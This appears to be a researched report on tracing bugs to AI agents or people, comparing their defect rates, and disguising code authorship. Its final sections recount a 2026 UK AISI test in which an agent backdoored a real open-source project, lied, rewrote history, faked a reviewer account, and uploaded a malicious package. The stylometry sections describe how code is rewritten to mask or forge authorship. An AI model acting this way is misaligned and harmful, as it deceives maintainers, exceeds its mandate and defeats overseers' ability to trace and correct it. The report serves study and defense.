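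They then corrected four labels and dropped 12 cases that had no single clear answer. On the remaining 67, Claude Code's precision and recall were both 94%. That figure probably overstates its accuracy on ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed many of the hardest cases and had looked for wrong labels mainly where a correction could help Claude Code. Its lead over the other methods is more convincing than the 94%.

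All these tests also give SZZ the bug-fixing commit, so they don't test its first step, which is finding that commit. Lyu, Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were not bug fixes, often because someone had filed an improvement request as a bug. A study that starts from a project's bug reports has this error in addition to the others.

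### Bugs that no commit introduced

Some bugs appear without any change to the code. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) lists three external causes: changes in the software's environment, changes in user requirements, and bugs in third-party libraries. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) gives the example of software that works until the system it runs on upgrades a library.

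Suppose Ines lowers the threshold for free delivery to 40 euros but nobody updates the code. A customer reports the old threshold as a bug, and a developer changes `total >= 50` to `total >= 40`. SZZ would trace the bug to Oskar's one-character correction, which was right when he made it. Whenever a fix changes an existing line, basic SZZ attributes the bug to an earlier commit, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

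According to *InEx-Bug* (2026), a dataset of bugs in JavaScript packages, earlier research found that 9% to 21% of the bugs in OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform, had external causes. Bugs with external causes can also distort other research. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021) found that removing them from the data changed the AUC of models that predict risky commits by up to 16 percentage points.

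The tests above barely cover such bugs, because the Linux and GitHub data include only fixes for which a developer had named an introducing commit. Simple-SZZ-Agent has a precision of 82% on Linux, but this would fall to about 70% if 15% of a project's bugs had external causes and the agent still named a commit for each of them. Kondo and colleagues' prompt allowed an agent to answer that no commit was responsible, but we can't tell from their data how reliably it would do so.

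### Bugs that take two changes

The courier bug has the opposite problem, because two commits contributed to it. Customers would have paid the right price if Priya had written `min(prices)` or if the second agent had kept the sort. Under a common test, a commit is a cause of a bug if the bug would not exist without it, so both commits are causes.

Researchers have settled such cases differently. AgentSZZ's instructions exclude a commit that merely triggers an existing bug. Under that rule, the bug traces to Priya's commit if her function was already faulty, and to the second agent's if it wasn't. SZZBench requires a method to name every commit that the failure depends on, which here means both. In 46 of its repositories, the right answer for a single fix includes two or three commits. The best configuration solved 11 of these, and no configuration solved any of the other 35.

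In four of Kondo and colleagues' nine ambiguous cases, an earlier commit had introduced a hidden weakness, and a later one had exposed it by changing how the program used the code. The researchers ran versions of the affected code from different points in the commit history with the same input. The code worked before the later commit, failed after it and worked again after the fix.

This is good evidence of when a failure began, but the result depends on what the test covers. A test of the shop's whole checkout would first fail at the second agent's commit. A test that passes an unsorted list directly to `cheapest` would fail from the day Priya wrote the function. To choose between these tests, the shop has to decide whether the function was supposed to accept unsorted prices. A comment saying "prices must be sorted" would help Priya's case considerably. Without one, the history shows how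 the two changes combined to cause the failure, but not which author should have prevented it.

### From the commit to its author

Tracing a bug is useful even when nobody cares who wrote the code. Kernel developers use the "Fixes:" lines to decide which older versions of Linux need a repair. Holding someone responsible requires a higher standard of tracing, and an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Lyu, Shi and colleagues examined 50 of AgentSZZ's mistakes and found that the agent had reported high confidence in 40 of them. Running the code before and after the suspected commit is a much better check.

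Even a correct trace identifies only a commit, and the name on it can be misleading if the agent worked on Oskar's laptop or the project squashed several authors' changes together. The commit may also omit the reason for the change. If Oskar had told the agent to stop sorting the prices, the mistake would be his, but the commit might not mention his instruction.

Tracing errors can also affect some authors more than others. The original SZZ attributes a bug to whoever last changed the faulty line, so it tends to wrongly attribute bugs to authors who reformat and reorganize other people's code. If a team gave all such work to agents, the agents' bug count would rise even if they never introduced a bug.

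## Comparing the defects of agents and people

To find out whether agents write buggier code than people, researchers need to know who wrote each change and whether it introduced a defect. Agent signatures show who wrote a change but miss much of the agents' work, and methods for tracing bugs often identify the wrong commit. These errors carry over into the comparison and are one reason why studies from 2026 disagree.

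### Counts without a comparison group

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of vulnerabilities from AI-written code. It starts from published security advisories, finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability and runs `git blame` on the repaired files. If blame leads to a commit with an AI signature, a language model judges whether that commit caused the vulnerability. By March 24, 2026, the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories, of which 24% had a fix, and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools.

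These figures don't give a defect rate because they leave out the AI commits that caused no vulnerability. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The lab could confirm only about 20 cases there because most of the AI traces are gone.

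The trend over time is no easier to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. But Claude Code's signatures also became far more common in widely used packages over those months, so the tracker would probably have found more cases even if AI-written code had not become more dangerous.

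In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) compared code before and after each commit instead of using `git blame`. They collected about 302,600 signed AI commits from 6,299 repositories and ran static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, on both versions of each changed file. They attributed a warning to the commit if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. In Intel's librealsense, for instance, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, and the bug remained for more than three weeks.

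Liu and colleagues found 484,366 issues, and 22.7% of those they could track were still in the latest version of the code. Of all the issues, 89.3% were "code smells" such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may not affect what it does. Only 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total, introduced likely errors in the program's behavior. The study included no human commits, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

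### Three comparisons with people's code

| | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Xia and Miller | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a defect | A later pull request repairs the change | A bug-fixing commit changes the line | The pull request contains a bug-introducing commit |
| Agents' work | 2,012 merged pull requests | About 31,000 commits | 2,275 merged pull requests |
| People's work | 4,063 merged pull requests | About 339,000 commits | 2,275 merged pull requests |
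| Result | Odds of a fix 1.62 times as high for agents | Bug-fix rate 1.51 times as high for agents | Agents similar or slightly better |

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from popular repositories in AIDev and used the dataset's labels to separate agents' work from people's. For each pull request, they searched the next 30 days for a merged fix that edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the fix repaired the change made in that pull request. One of the researchers checked a sample and found that 90% of the repairs the model had accepted were genuine, for both agents and people.

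Repairs followed 74 of the agents' 2,012 pull requests (3.7%) and 95 of the people's 4,063 (2.3%). In the 218 repositories with both kinds of pull request, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 1.10 to 2.39. The language model's judging step excluded most apparent repairs as not directly fixing the original change. Counting them would have raised the percentages to 20.9% for agents and 14.7% for people, widening the gap from 1.3 to 6.2 percentage points.

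Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits by names, email addresses and signatures, and later bug fixes by file types and keywords, using a language model for unclear cases. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Comparing lines only within the same repository and adjusting for file type, they found that the rate was 51% higher for agents (confidence interval 6% to 116%). Agents' commits also introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of source code as people's.

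This result depends heavily on which commits count as bug fixes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied a similar design to their own data from 215 repositories. Agents' lines had 0.68 times the human rate of bug fixes when keywords took priority in classifying commits, and 1.37 times the human rate when language models classified them. Neither difference was statistically significant. One commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines counted as a bug fix under the keyword rules because its message began with "fix:", but two of the three language models classified it as an improvement. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with a person on 100 commits, so their labels may be much better than those from the keyword rules.

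*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared equal numbers of agents' and people's merged pull requests from popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Other outcomes favor agents. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which can stop other code from working, in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. But a breaking change may be deliberate, so these aren't defect rates either.

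### How label errors change the gap

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 6% of agents' commits and 4% of people's really introduce a defect, and that a fifth of the commits labeled human are unsigned agent work. The "human" commits then have a defect rate of 80% × 4% + 20% × 6% = 4.4%, so the measured gap is 1.6 percentage points instead of 2. The table also includes the effect of errors in bug tracing.

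| Errors in the data | Agents' apparent rate | People's apparent rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| A fifth of "human" commits are agents' | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| Also, tracing finds 70% of faulty commits and blames 2% of sound ones | 6.1% | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| The same, but tracing blames 4% of sound "agent" commits | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| The same, but tracing blames 4% of sound "human" commits instead | 6.1% | 6.9% | −0.8 |

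In the third row, the apparent defect rate for agents is close to the true rate only because the missed defects and those wrongly attributed to agents nearly cancel out. Errors in tracing defects shrink the apparent gap between agents and people if they affect both groups equally. If they affect one group more, perhaps because it did most of the reformatting, they can widen or reverse the gap.

The 4.4% is also correct only if unsigned agent work is as buggy as signed agent work. If developers remove signatures mostly from work they have checked carefully, the unsigned commits might have a defect rate of only 4%, and the gap would stay at 2 points. If careless developers remove them and the unsigned commits have a defect rate of 14%, the gap disappears.

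Errors like these could explain why Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no clear difference. With 2,275 changes in each group, a study would usually detect the true gap of 2 points in this example, but would miss the apparent gap of 1.1 points more than half the time. Their result is therefore compatible with a real difference of the size the other two studies found.

The share of hidden agent work is unknown. In a sample of 200 "human" pull requests, Rahman and colleagues found visible signs of AI authorship in an estimated 5.5%, which would reduce a 2-point gap only slightly. Agent work that leaves no trace would add to that share. Labels on agents' work are imperfect too. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 agent pull requests in which people had made all the substantive changes in 6.2% and some of them in another 21.8%.

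### Size, tasks, review and time

Even with correct labels, a comparison could be unfair because agents and people make different kinds of changes. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changes 60 lines and the median human commit from the same period changes 21. If every line were equally risky, the agent's commit would be nearly three times as likely to contain a defect. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, also found that agents' commits are larger. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller than human ones and needed more modification later, so adjusting for size won't always make the agents' results look better.

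Xia and Miller used rates per line, which remove most of the effect of size but give large changes more influence. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people's pull requests contain many lines of third-party and machine-generated code, most of them in a single file. Someone later changed 50% of the human lines if this code is included, but 30% if it is not. The researchers therefore excluded it and gave every pull request equal weight in their main analysis.

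Agents and people also get different tasks. In AIDev, a larger share of agents' pull requests add features, and new features may need more repairs than changes to documentation. Xia and Miller's adjustment for file type accounts for some of this difference, but it can't account for how hard a task was. If developers give agents the easy tasks, agents will look better than they are. Assigning tasks at random would solve the problem, but that wasn't possible in these studies because they used existing repositories.

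Review affects which defects reach the main code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests under the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. But projects merged only 12% of the agents' unapproved pull requests, compared with 61% of the people's. These figures imply that about four in five merged agent pull requests had outside approval, compared with fewer than two in three merged human ones. If approval catches bugs, a comparison of merged code in these projects would favor agents.

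However, approval may come from another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among reviewed pull requests, 8% of those from agents and 25% of those from people had only human reviewers.

Agents' code is also younger, so there has been less time to find its bugs. In Xia and Miller's raw data, 75.8% of agents' lines survived unchanged, compared with 65.6% of people's. But when they compared lines of the same age in the same repository, agents' lines were changed at 1.11 times the human rate, a difference that could be due to chance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues controlled for age by using the same 30-day window for every pull request.

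Comparing changes from the same repository and month reduces several of these problems, because the project's rules, tests and maintainers are the same and users have had equally long to report bugs. It doesn't correct for the size of the changes, the difficulty of the tasks or special treatment of agents' work.

A before-and-after study of whole projects doesn't need to identify the author of each commit, so unsigned commits can't distort it. Xia and Miller cite one such study, by He and colleagues, of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but code complexity and static-analysis warnings rose and stayed higher. Other changes around the time of adoption, such as new staff or a push for faster releases, can still distort this kind of comparison.

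### How long agents' code lasts and who repairs it

Survival studies measure how long code stays unchanged after a merge. This is only indirect evidence of quality, because people also change good code to add features. *Will It Survive?* found that agents' lines were changed at 0.83 times the rate of people's lines in the same repositories when every pull request was weighted equally, but found no statistically significant difference when every line was.

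Rahman and colleagues' later paper repeated the comparison in 88 ways. Code from a group of four agents, mainly Copilot, usually lasted longer than people's or about as long. Devin's results depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across repositories and treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses. But one commit often changes many lines in a repository, so treating them as independent exaggerates the certainty of the result. When the researchers allowed for this and compared code only within repositories, none of the 22 analyses found a difference. However, only 31 repositories contained both Devin's and people's code, so these analyses could have missed even a twofold difference.

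The studies also seem to disagree about who maintains agents' code, which may well be because agents do most of the quick repairs and people do most of the later work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only direct repairs within 30 days, and found that the same agent submitted 69.6% of the verified repairs to agents' pull requests. Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of change over at least five months, and found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. That share also depends on which signatures count as agent work, and falls to 83.7% if co-author trailers are included.

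### From a group to one defect

The two studies that found a clear difference suggest that agents' code needed bug fixes about one and a half times as often as people's. This is moderate evidence about agents in active open-source projects between early 2025 and spring 2026. It doesn't show that agents would do worse than people on the same tasks, and newer agents may do better or worse. The survival studies don't support the idea that projects quickly discard agents' code.

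Even an accurate group rate is weak evidence of who caused a particular bug. Suppose agents wrote 60 of the shop's 1,000 commits, with the invented defect rates of 6% for agents and 4% for people. Agents would have introduced about four defects and people about 38, so a manager who blamed an agent for each new bug would be wrong about nine times out of ten, despite the agents' higher rate.

If an investigator has narrowed the search to one agent commit and one human commit, the same rates imply only a 60% chance that the agent's commit is the cause. Running the program before and after each commit, as with the courier bug, would provide far stronger evidence.

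## Rewriting code to hide or imitate its author

Most tests of code stylometry use programs whose authors had no reason to disguise their style. *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno, 2018) describes two goals that an author with such a reason may have, masking and forgery. Masking changes a program so that an attribution method no longer names its real author. Forgery makes the method name a specific other person, so a successful forgery also masks the real author.

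Masking can have honest motives. Simko and colleagues mention a developer who wants to release a digital currency anonymously and another who writes anti-censorship software in a country that forbids it. Their examples of forgery have victims. An intruder with a stolen account adds malicious code to a project in the account owner's style, or someone makes a colleague appear to have written banned software.

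Forging another author's style is a bigger problem for accountability than masking one's own. Someone who adds a backdoor to the shop's checkout and masks their style may go unidentified, but if they use Priya's account and imitate her style, she may be wrongly blamed. An investigator who knows that anyone can fill in Git's author field might check the code's style as independent evidence, and the forged style would seem to confirm that Priya wrote it.

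### Programmers imitating each other

Simko and colleagues tested Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' authorship classifier, then the best available for C and C++. They asked 28 programmers to study the code of two Google Code Jam contestants and then alter one contestant's program to look like the other's. The programmers had no training in forgery, and a formatter had already removed most differences in layout.

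The forgers produced 27 usable forgeries. The classifier attributed 61% of first attempts to the intended victim, rising to 70% once the forgers could check their work against it. It failed to identify the original author in 80% of the final attempts. These figures are averages over versions of the classifier with 5, 20 and 50 candidate authors. Nearly all the changes were small and local, and did not change the algorithm.

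Another 21 programmers judged who had written each program. At first they didn't know about the forgeries, which fooled them 57% of the time. After a warning, they judged the same programs again and the forgeries fooled them 24% of the time. But they also became suspicious of genuine code, and their accuracy on it dropped from 93% to 76%.

### An automatic attack on 204 programmers

A year later, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, automated the rewriting of code to mislead authorship classifiers. They collected 1,632 C++ programs by 204 contestants who had each solved the same eight problems. They trained two classifiers on seven of the problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each problem had served as the test. One classifier was again the random forest by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, and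 the other was a neural network by Abuhamad and colleagues that uses only a program's words and symbols.

The attack changes how a program is written but not what it does, as in the two versions of the shop's delivery function. A search procedure tries sequences of these changes and uses the classifier's scores to choose among them, without access to the classifier's internals.

| | Random forest | Neural network |
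|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered programs | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Masking succeeded | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Forgery succeeded, with two samples of the victim's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Forgery succeeded, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |

Masking reduced both classifiers' accuracy to about 1%. It usually affected fewer than five lines, in programs that averaged 74. The forgery figures come from 20 of the contestants. The attack disguised each contestant's code as the work of each of the other 19.

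Every altered program gave the same output as before on the contest's test input, but the programs could still behave differently in other circumstances, such as when the computer runs out of memory. The changes were also hard to see. Fifteen students and professionals tried to tell altered programs from originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A stylistic match is therefore weak evidence when forgery is a serious possibility. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that Priya wrote the backdoor and that someone used this attack to imitate her. The random forest would attribute the backdoor to Priya about 90% of the time if she wrote it and 77% of the time if the forger did. A match would raise the probability that she wrote it only from 50% to 54%.

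Imitation has worked on ordinary projects as well as contest programs. *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects*, also from 2019, describes another imitation attack. According to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), it succeeded for every user in both a Code Jam dataset and a GitHub dataset.

### Language models as rewriters

These early attacks needed specially built software or a patient programmer. Now anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a program. Attribution methods have changed too, and many also use language models.

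In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven language models to identify which of 198 programmers wrote a solution on LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-Coder, was right 74% of the time. They then had GPT-4 rewrite 4,072 correctly attributed programs in 28 ways each, producing about 114,000 rewrites.

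Only 42% of the rewrites passed LeetCode's own tests. Dipongkor and colleagues also discarded those in which GPT-4 had not made exactly the change they asked for. The remaining 35,498 misled DeepSeek-Coder 29% of the time on programs that it had originally attributed correctly. The four smallest models did better, at 16% to 18%. Code Llama did worst, at 57%, but the researchers had been able to train it only partially. An older neural network that doesn't build on a language model was wrong 42% of the time.

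A smaller experiment used a classifier that attributes Java code to a project instead of a person. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rewrite ten samples in eight ways. They could compile and test half of the 160 rewrites. Of these 80, 46 still worked, and only eight of those also hid their origin.

| | Quiring and colleagues | Dipongkor and colleagues | Pordanesh and Tan |
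|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered code | 88% to 90% | 74% at best | 95% |
| Rewrites that hid the author or project | 99% | 16% to 57% of valid rewrites | 24% for GPT-3.5, 29% for GPT-4 |
| Rewrites that still worked | All, on the test inputs | 42% | 58% |
| Did the rewriter see the classifier's scores? | Yes | No | No |

The last row probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4 rewrote the code without feedback, while the 2019 attack received feedback on its progress after each change. Dipongkor and colleagues also tried an attack with access to the internals of five of their classifiers. It misled them 67% to 80% of the time, compared with 18% to 25% for GPT-4 when it made the same kind of change.

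The language models in these experiments are also several years old. Far fewer rewrites would probably fail today, because current coding agents can run a project's tests and repair what they break, though neither experiment tested this.

Someone who hides their style by having a language model rewrite their code could then be suspected of undisclosed AI use. When a model had completed or rewritten a human's program, the best classifier that Orel and colleagues tested usually labeled the result as entirely AI-generated.

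### Forgeries that didn't fool a new judge

Hiding from an unfamiliar classifier seems much easier than imitating someone well enough to fool it. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether two C++ programs had the same author. Neither model was specially trained for this, but with the best prompt both reached about 89% accuracy on unaltered programs. The researchers then altered programs with the method of Quiring and colleagues and with another called RoPGen.

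The models judged program pairs in sets of 100. When both programs were by the same author but one was disguised, the models failed to recognize the shared author in 44 to 88 pairs per set, depending on the model, the prompt and the attack. When one program imitated the other's author, they accepted only 3 to 26 forgeries per set. They also wrongly matched 2 to 24 of every 100 unaltered pairs by different authors, so imitation helped the forger very little.

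One likely reason is that both attacks were designed to fool older classifiers. Another is that a classifier with a fixed list of authors has to pick the closest one, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini could answer that the authors were different.

This makes a match stronger evidence for the investigator in Priya's case. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o recognized 84 of 100 genuine pairs and accepted 12 of 100 forgeries made with the 2019 method. Starting from even odds, a match would raise the probability that Priya wrote the backdoor to 88%, compared with 54% for the random forest. But that figure holds only if the forger couldn't practice on GPT-4o, which is available to anyone.

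Keeping the investigator's method secret only partly protects against forgery. When Quiring and colleagues developed forgeries against a substitute classifier, trained on different code by the same programmers, 52% of the forgeries also fooled the real classifier.

### What defenses recover

The simplest defense is to warn whoever is attributing the code that someone may have disguised it. With this warning in the prompt, GPT-4o's best accuracy against the 2019 attack rose from 65.5% to 70%. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, the same warning made almost no difference to Gemini. Human judges gained far more from a warning, but they also raised more false alarms.

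Another defense is to train the classifier on rewritten code. Two of the models that Dipongkor and colleagues tested had learned from altered copies of programs before they learned to recognize authors. With this training, GPT-4's rewrites misled one model 15.7% of the time instead of 17.8%, and the other 16.6% instead of 17.9%. The attack with access to the classifiers' internals still misled both at least 67% of the time.

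Training on disguised code worked better for distinguishing AI-generated code from human code. Orel and colleagues included programs by language models that had been instructed or trained to write like a person. Their best classifier labeled 72% of these programs as disguised, 19% as ordinary AI-generated code and 7% as human. The test programs came from the same sources as the training data, so the result shows only that a classifier can learn to recognize the kinds of disguise it was trained on.

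In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) converted every program to a standard form before the classifier saw it, which removed many of an attacker's changes. This improved accuracy on altered programs by as much as 70% over undefended classifiers. They also report accuracy 45% higher than that of classifiers trained on altered programs.

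Standardizing code also removes some genuine style, but a classifier may not need all of it. In the JavaScript experiments by Tihanyi and colleagues, accuracy fell only a few points after a tool mangled every program in the same way. The more serious limitation is that the designer must anticipate the attacker's changes, and a language model can restructure a whole program in ways that no fixed set of conversions would reverse.

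Developers of language models could also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the generated code that a matching detector can find. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) reports a test in which several models rewrote 250 watermarked programs. The watermark survived in 32.8% of the programs rewritten by GPT-3.5 and in fewer of those rewritten by stronger models. According to the paper, it survived in the 32.8% because GPT-3.5 rewrote the code incompletely, not because the watermark was strong.

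### Agent detectors and an author who wants to hide

Detectors of agents' commits and pull requests are probably easier to evade than code stylometry, because they rely mostly on the text that accompanies the code. In AgenTag's measurements, the length of the pull request's description was the most informative feature for telling agents apart, followed by how evenly the change was spread across files and then the average length of the commit messages. Ghaleb acknowledges that detection isn't "evasion-proof" and that an adversary who imitated human style could lower its accuracy.

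We can only infer how much lower, because the tests used agents' ordinary work. The best indication comes from Horikawa and colleagues, whose detectors did only a little better than guessing on Claude Code's commits when these were paired with human commits of similar size. Those agent commits were similar in size to human ones by chance. Someone who wanted to hide an agent's work could match the size deliberately, and the detectors would probably do about as badly.

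There are some reasons to expect a smaller effect. The size of a change depends partly on the task, so an author can't choose it as freely as the length of a message. Copilot's commits also remained easier to recognize than Claude Code's after pairing. Ghaleb removed all length measurements and formatting habits and could still identify the agent from the remaining measurements, with a weighted F1 of 0.762, down from 0.883. That test covered only agents, though, and none of them was trying to look like a person.

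A detector could also examine the wording of commit messages. Evidence from ordinary prose is mixed on whether language models can disguise that too. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4o imitated individual writers but failed to fool established methods of checking authorship. It also cites a study of more strategic attacks with open models, in which up to 92% of attempts to hide an author and up to 78% of attempts to imitate one succeeded. Passing as a human developer should be easier than imitating a particular writer. But commit messages are also much shorter than most prose, which leaves less text for judging whether a person or a model wrote them.

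If this inference is right, a detector would mostly find agent work that nobody had tried to hide. It would help little in an investigation, where the person who disguised a commit is often the one who matters most.

A person can shift blame onto an agent without imitating its style, because the agent writes in that style for whoever runs it. If Oskar wanted a flaw in the checkout to look like the agent's mistake, he could ask the agent to write the faulty code. The style and signature would both be genuine, so an investigator would need a record of his instructions to discover his part in it.

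## The malicious pull request from a UK government test in July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project during a British government test and used an invented identity to vouch for it. The organization that ran the agent had kept the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, so the organization's investigators could establish that nobody had asked the agent to attack the project. The code, the accounts and the Git history could not have shown this.

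The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed the incident on August 4 in its *Incident Report*. AISI had been measuring how well models can break into computer networks. In each run, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network called a cyber range. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous activity. It ran the exercise 122 times, with seven models on two ranges.

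### Thirty-four hours of trying

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, gives the fullest published sequence of events. In one run, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a repository whose name matched a word from the exercise's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in network data the agent had collected. Neither developer was involved in the test, but the agent planned to hide malicious code in one developer's software, wait for a machine in the simulated network to install the update, and then take control of that machine.

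The agent opened a pull request that combined the malicious code with a working bug fix. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and replaced the branch's history to remove the evidence. It used a second account to pose as an ordinary user who had checked the code and seen no problem, then thanked that user from the first account. Each time someone exposed the malicious code, the agent substituted a new version, producing three in all. It spent 34 hours on the attempt, but the maintainer closed the pull request.

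The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm. If the maintainer had merged the pull request, the malicious code could have reached everyone who worked on the repository or downloaded a later release.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

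| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These rates can't be fairly compared, because AISI hasn't shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them.

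### A false witness and an altered record

The agent used the second account to try to fake a review. A favorable comment from another user normally carries weight because that user didn't write the code, but here the contributor and the apparent reviewer were the same agent. A maintainer who only counted opinions would have seen two accounts defending the code and one person objecting.

Rewriting the branch falsified a different part of the record. Developers often replace a branch's commits for honest reasons, such as combining small corrections, and anyone who downloads the branch afterwards normally gets only the new version. A maintainer who arrived after the rewrite and looked only at the branch might have concluded the bystander was mistaken.

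The attempt failed because the agent didn't control all the evidence. The bystander's warning remained in the discussion, and other people could have kept copies of the earlier code. AISI also describes a member of the public, possibly the same person, who was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. The agent didn't need to imitate a real programmer's style for either deception, because both accounts belonged to invented people.

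### What each party could establish

The table lists the evidence available to each party and, separately, what that evidence could prove. AISI's public report doesn't describe GitHub's internal checks, so the second row covers what a hosting site's records can normally show.

| Party | Evidence | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer and bystander | The code and the discussion | The code was malicious | Who or what controlled the accounts |
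| GitHub | Account activity and AISI's notification | The accounts had broken its rules | Who had given the instructions |
| AISI | A network alert, then the transcripts | Which run was responsible and what the agent's task was | What the model believed |
| Anthropic | AISI's transcripts and its own experiments | How the model behaved in similar situations | What the model believed |

The maintainer could reject the code just by reading it, without knowing who had written it. But the same pull request could have come from a criminal, an agent following a criminal's orders, or an agent that nobody had told to attack anyone.

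GitHub might have been able to link the two accounts to each other from its account data, such as similar login times. Tracing them to AISI would have been harder, because the agent sent some of its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Even tracing them to AISI would not have identified the run, since several agents used the same accounts. AISI itself notified GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service.

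On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The alert identified the machine but not the purpose of the traffic. Staff found the pull request when they reviewed the agent's activity.

Only the session logs could then show that the same agent had opened the pull request and invented its supporter, and that its task was to solve the cyber range. AISI concluded that the agent "was never instructed to deceive". The logs also recorded intentions that had no visible result. For instance, after the public challenge, the agent considered continuing under a new identity.

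Such a log would also show a request for faulty code, like Oskar's. AISI's logs contained a legitimate task instead.

### Searching for other incidents

AISI stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, it checked all 122 runs using automated scans of the transcripts and review by experts. By early August, it had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

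Anthropic had recently searched its own tests in a similar way, and its experience shows how such a search can miss an incident. On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

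In a later assessment, published in September, Anthropic said its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, but had missed others in which Claude also had access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review, and they included a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

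Finding the four known incidents shows that the new search can detect similar ones, but not how many incidents of other kinds it would miss. The count of Replit's commits had the same problem.

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions or coordinate with other agents in the four incidents, but agents in AISI's test did both. An investigator of that test would have misread the evidence by assuming that each account belonged to one agent, or that the branch still contained its original commits.

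### Replaying the attack in a simulation

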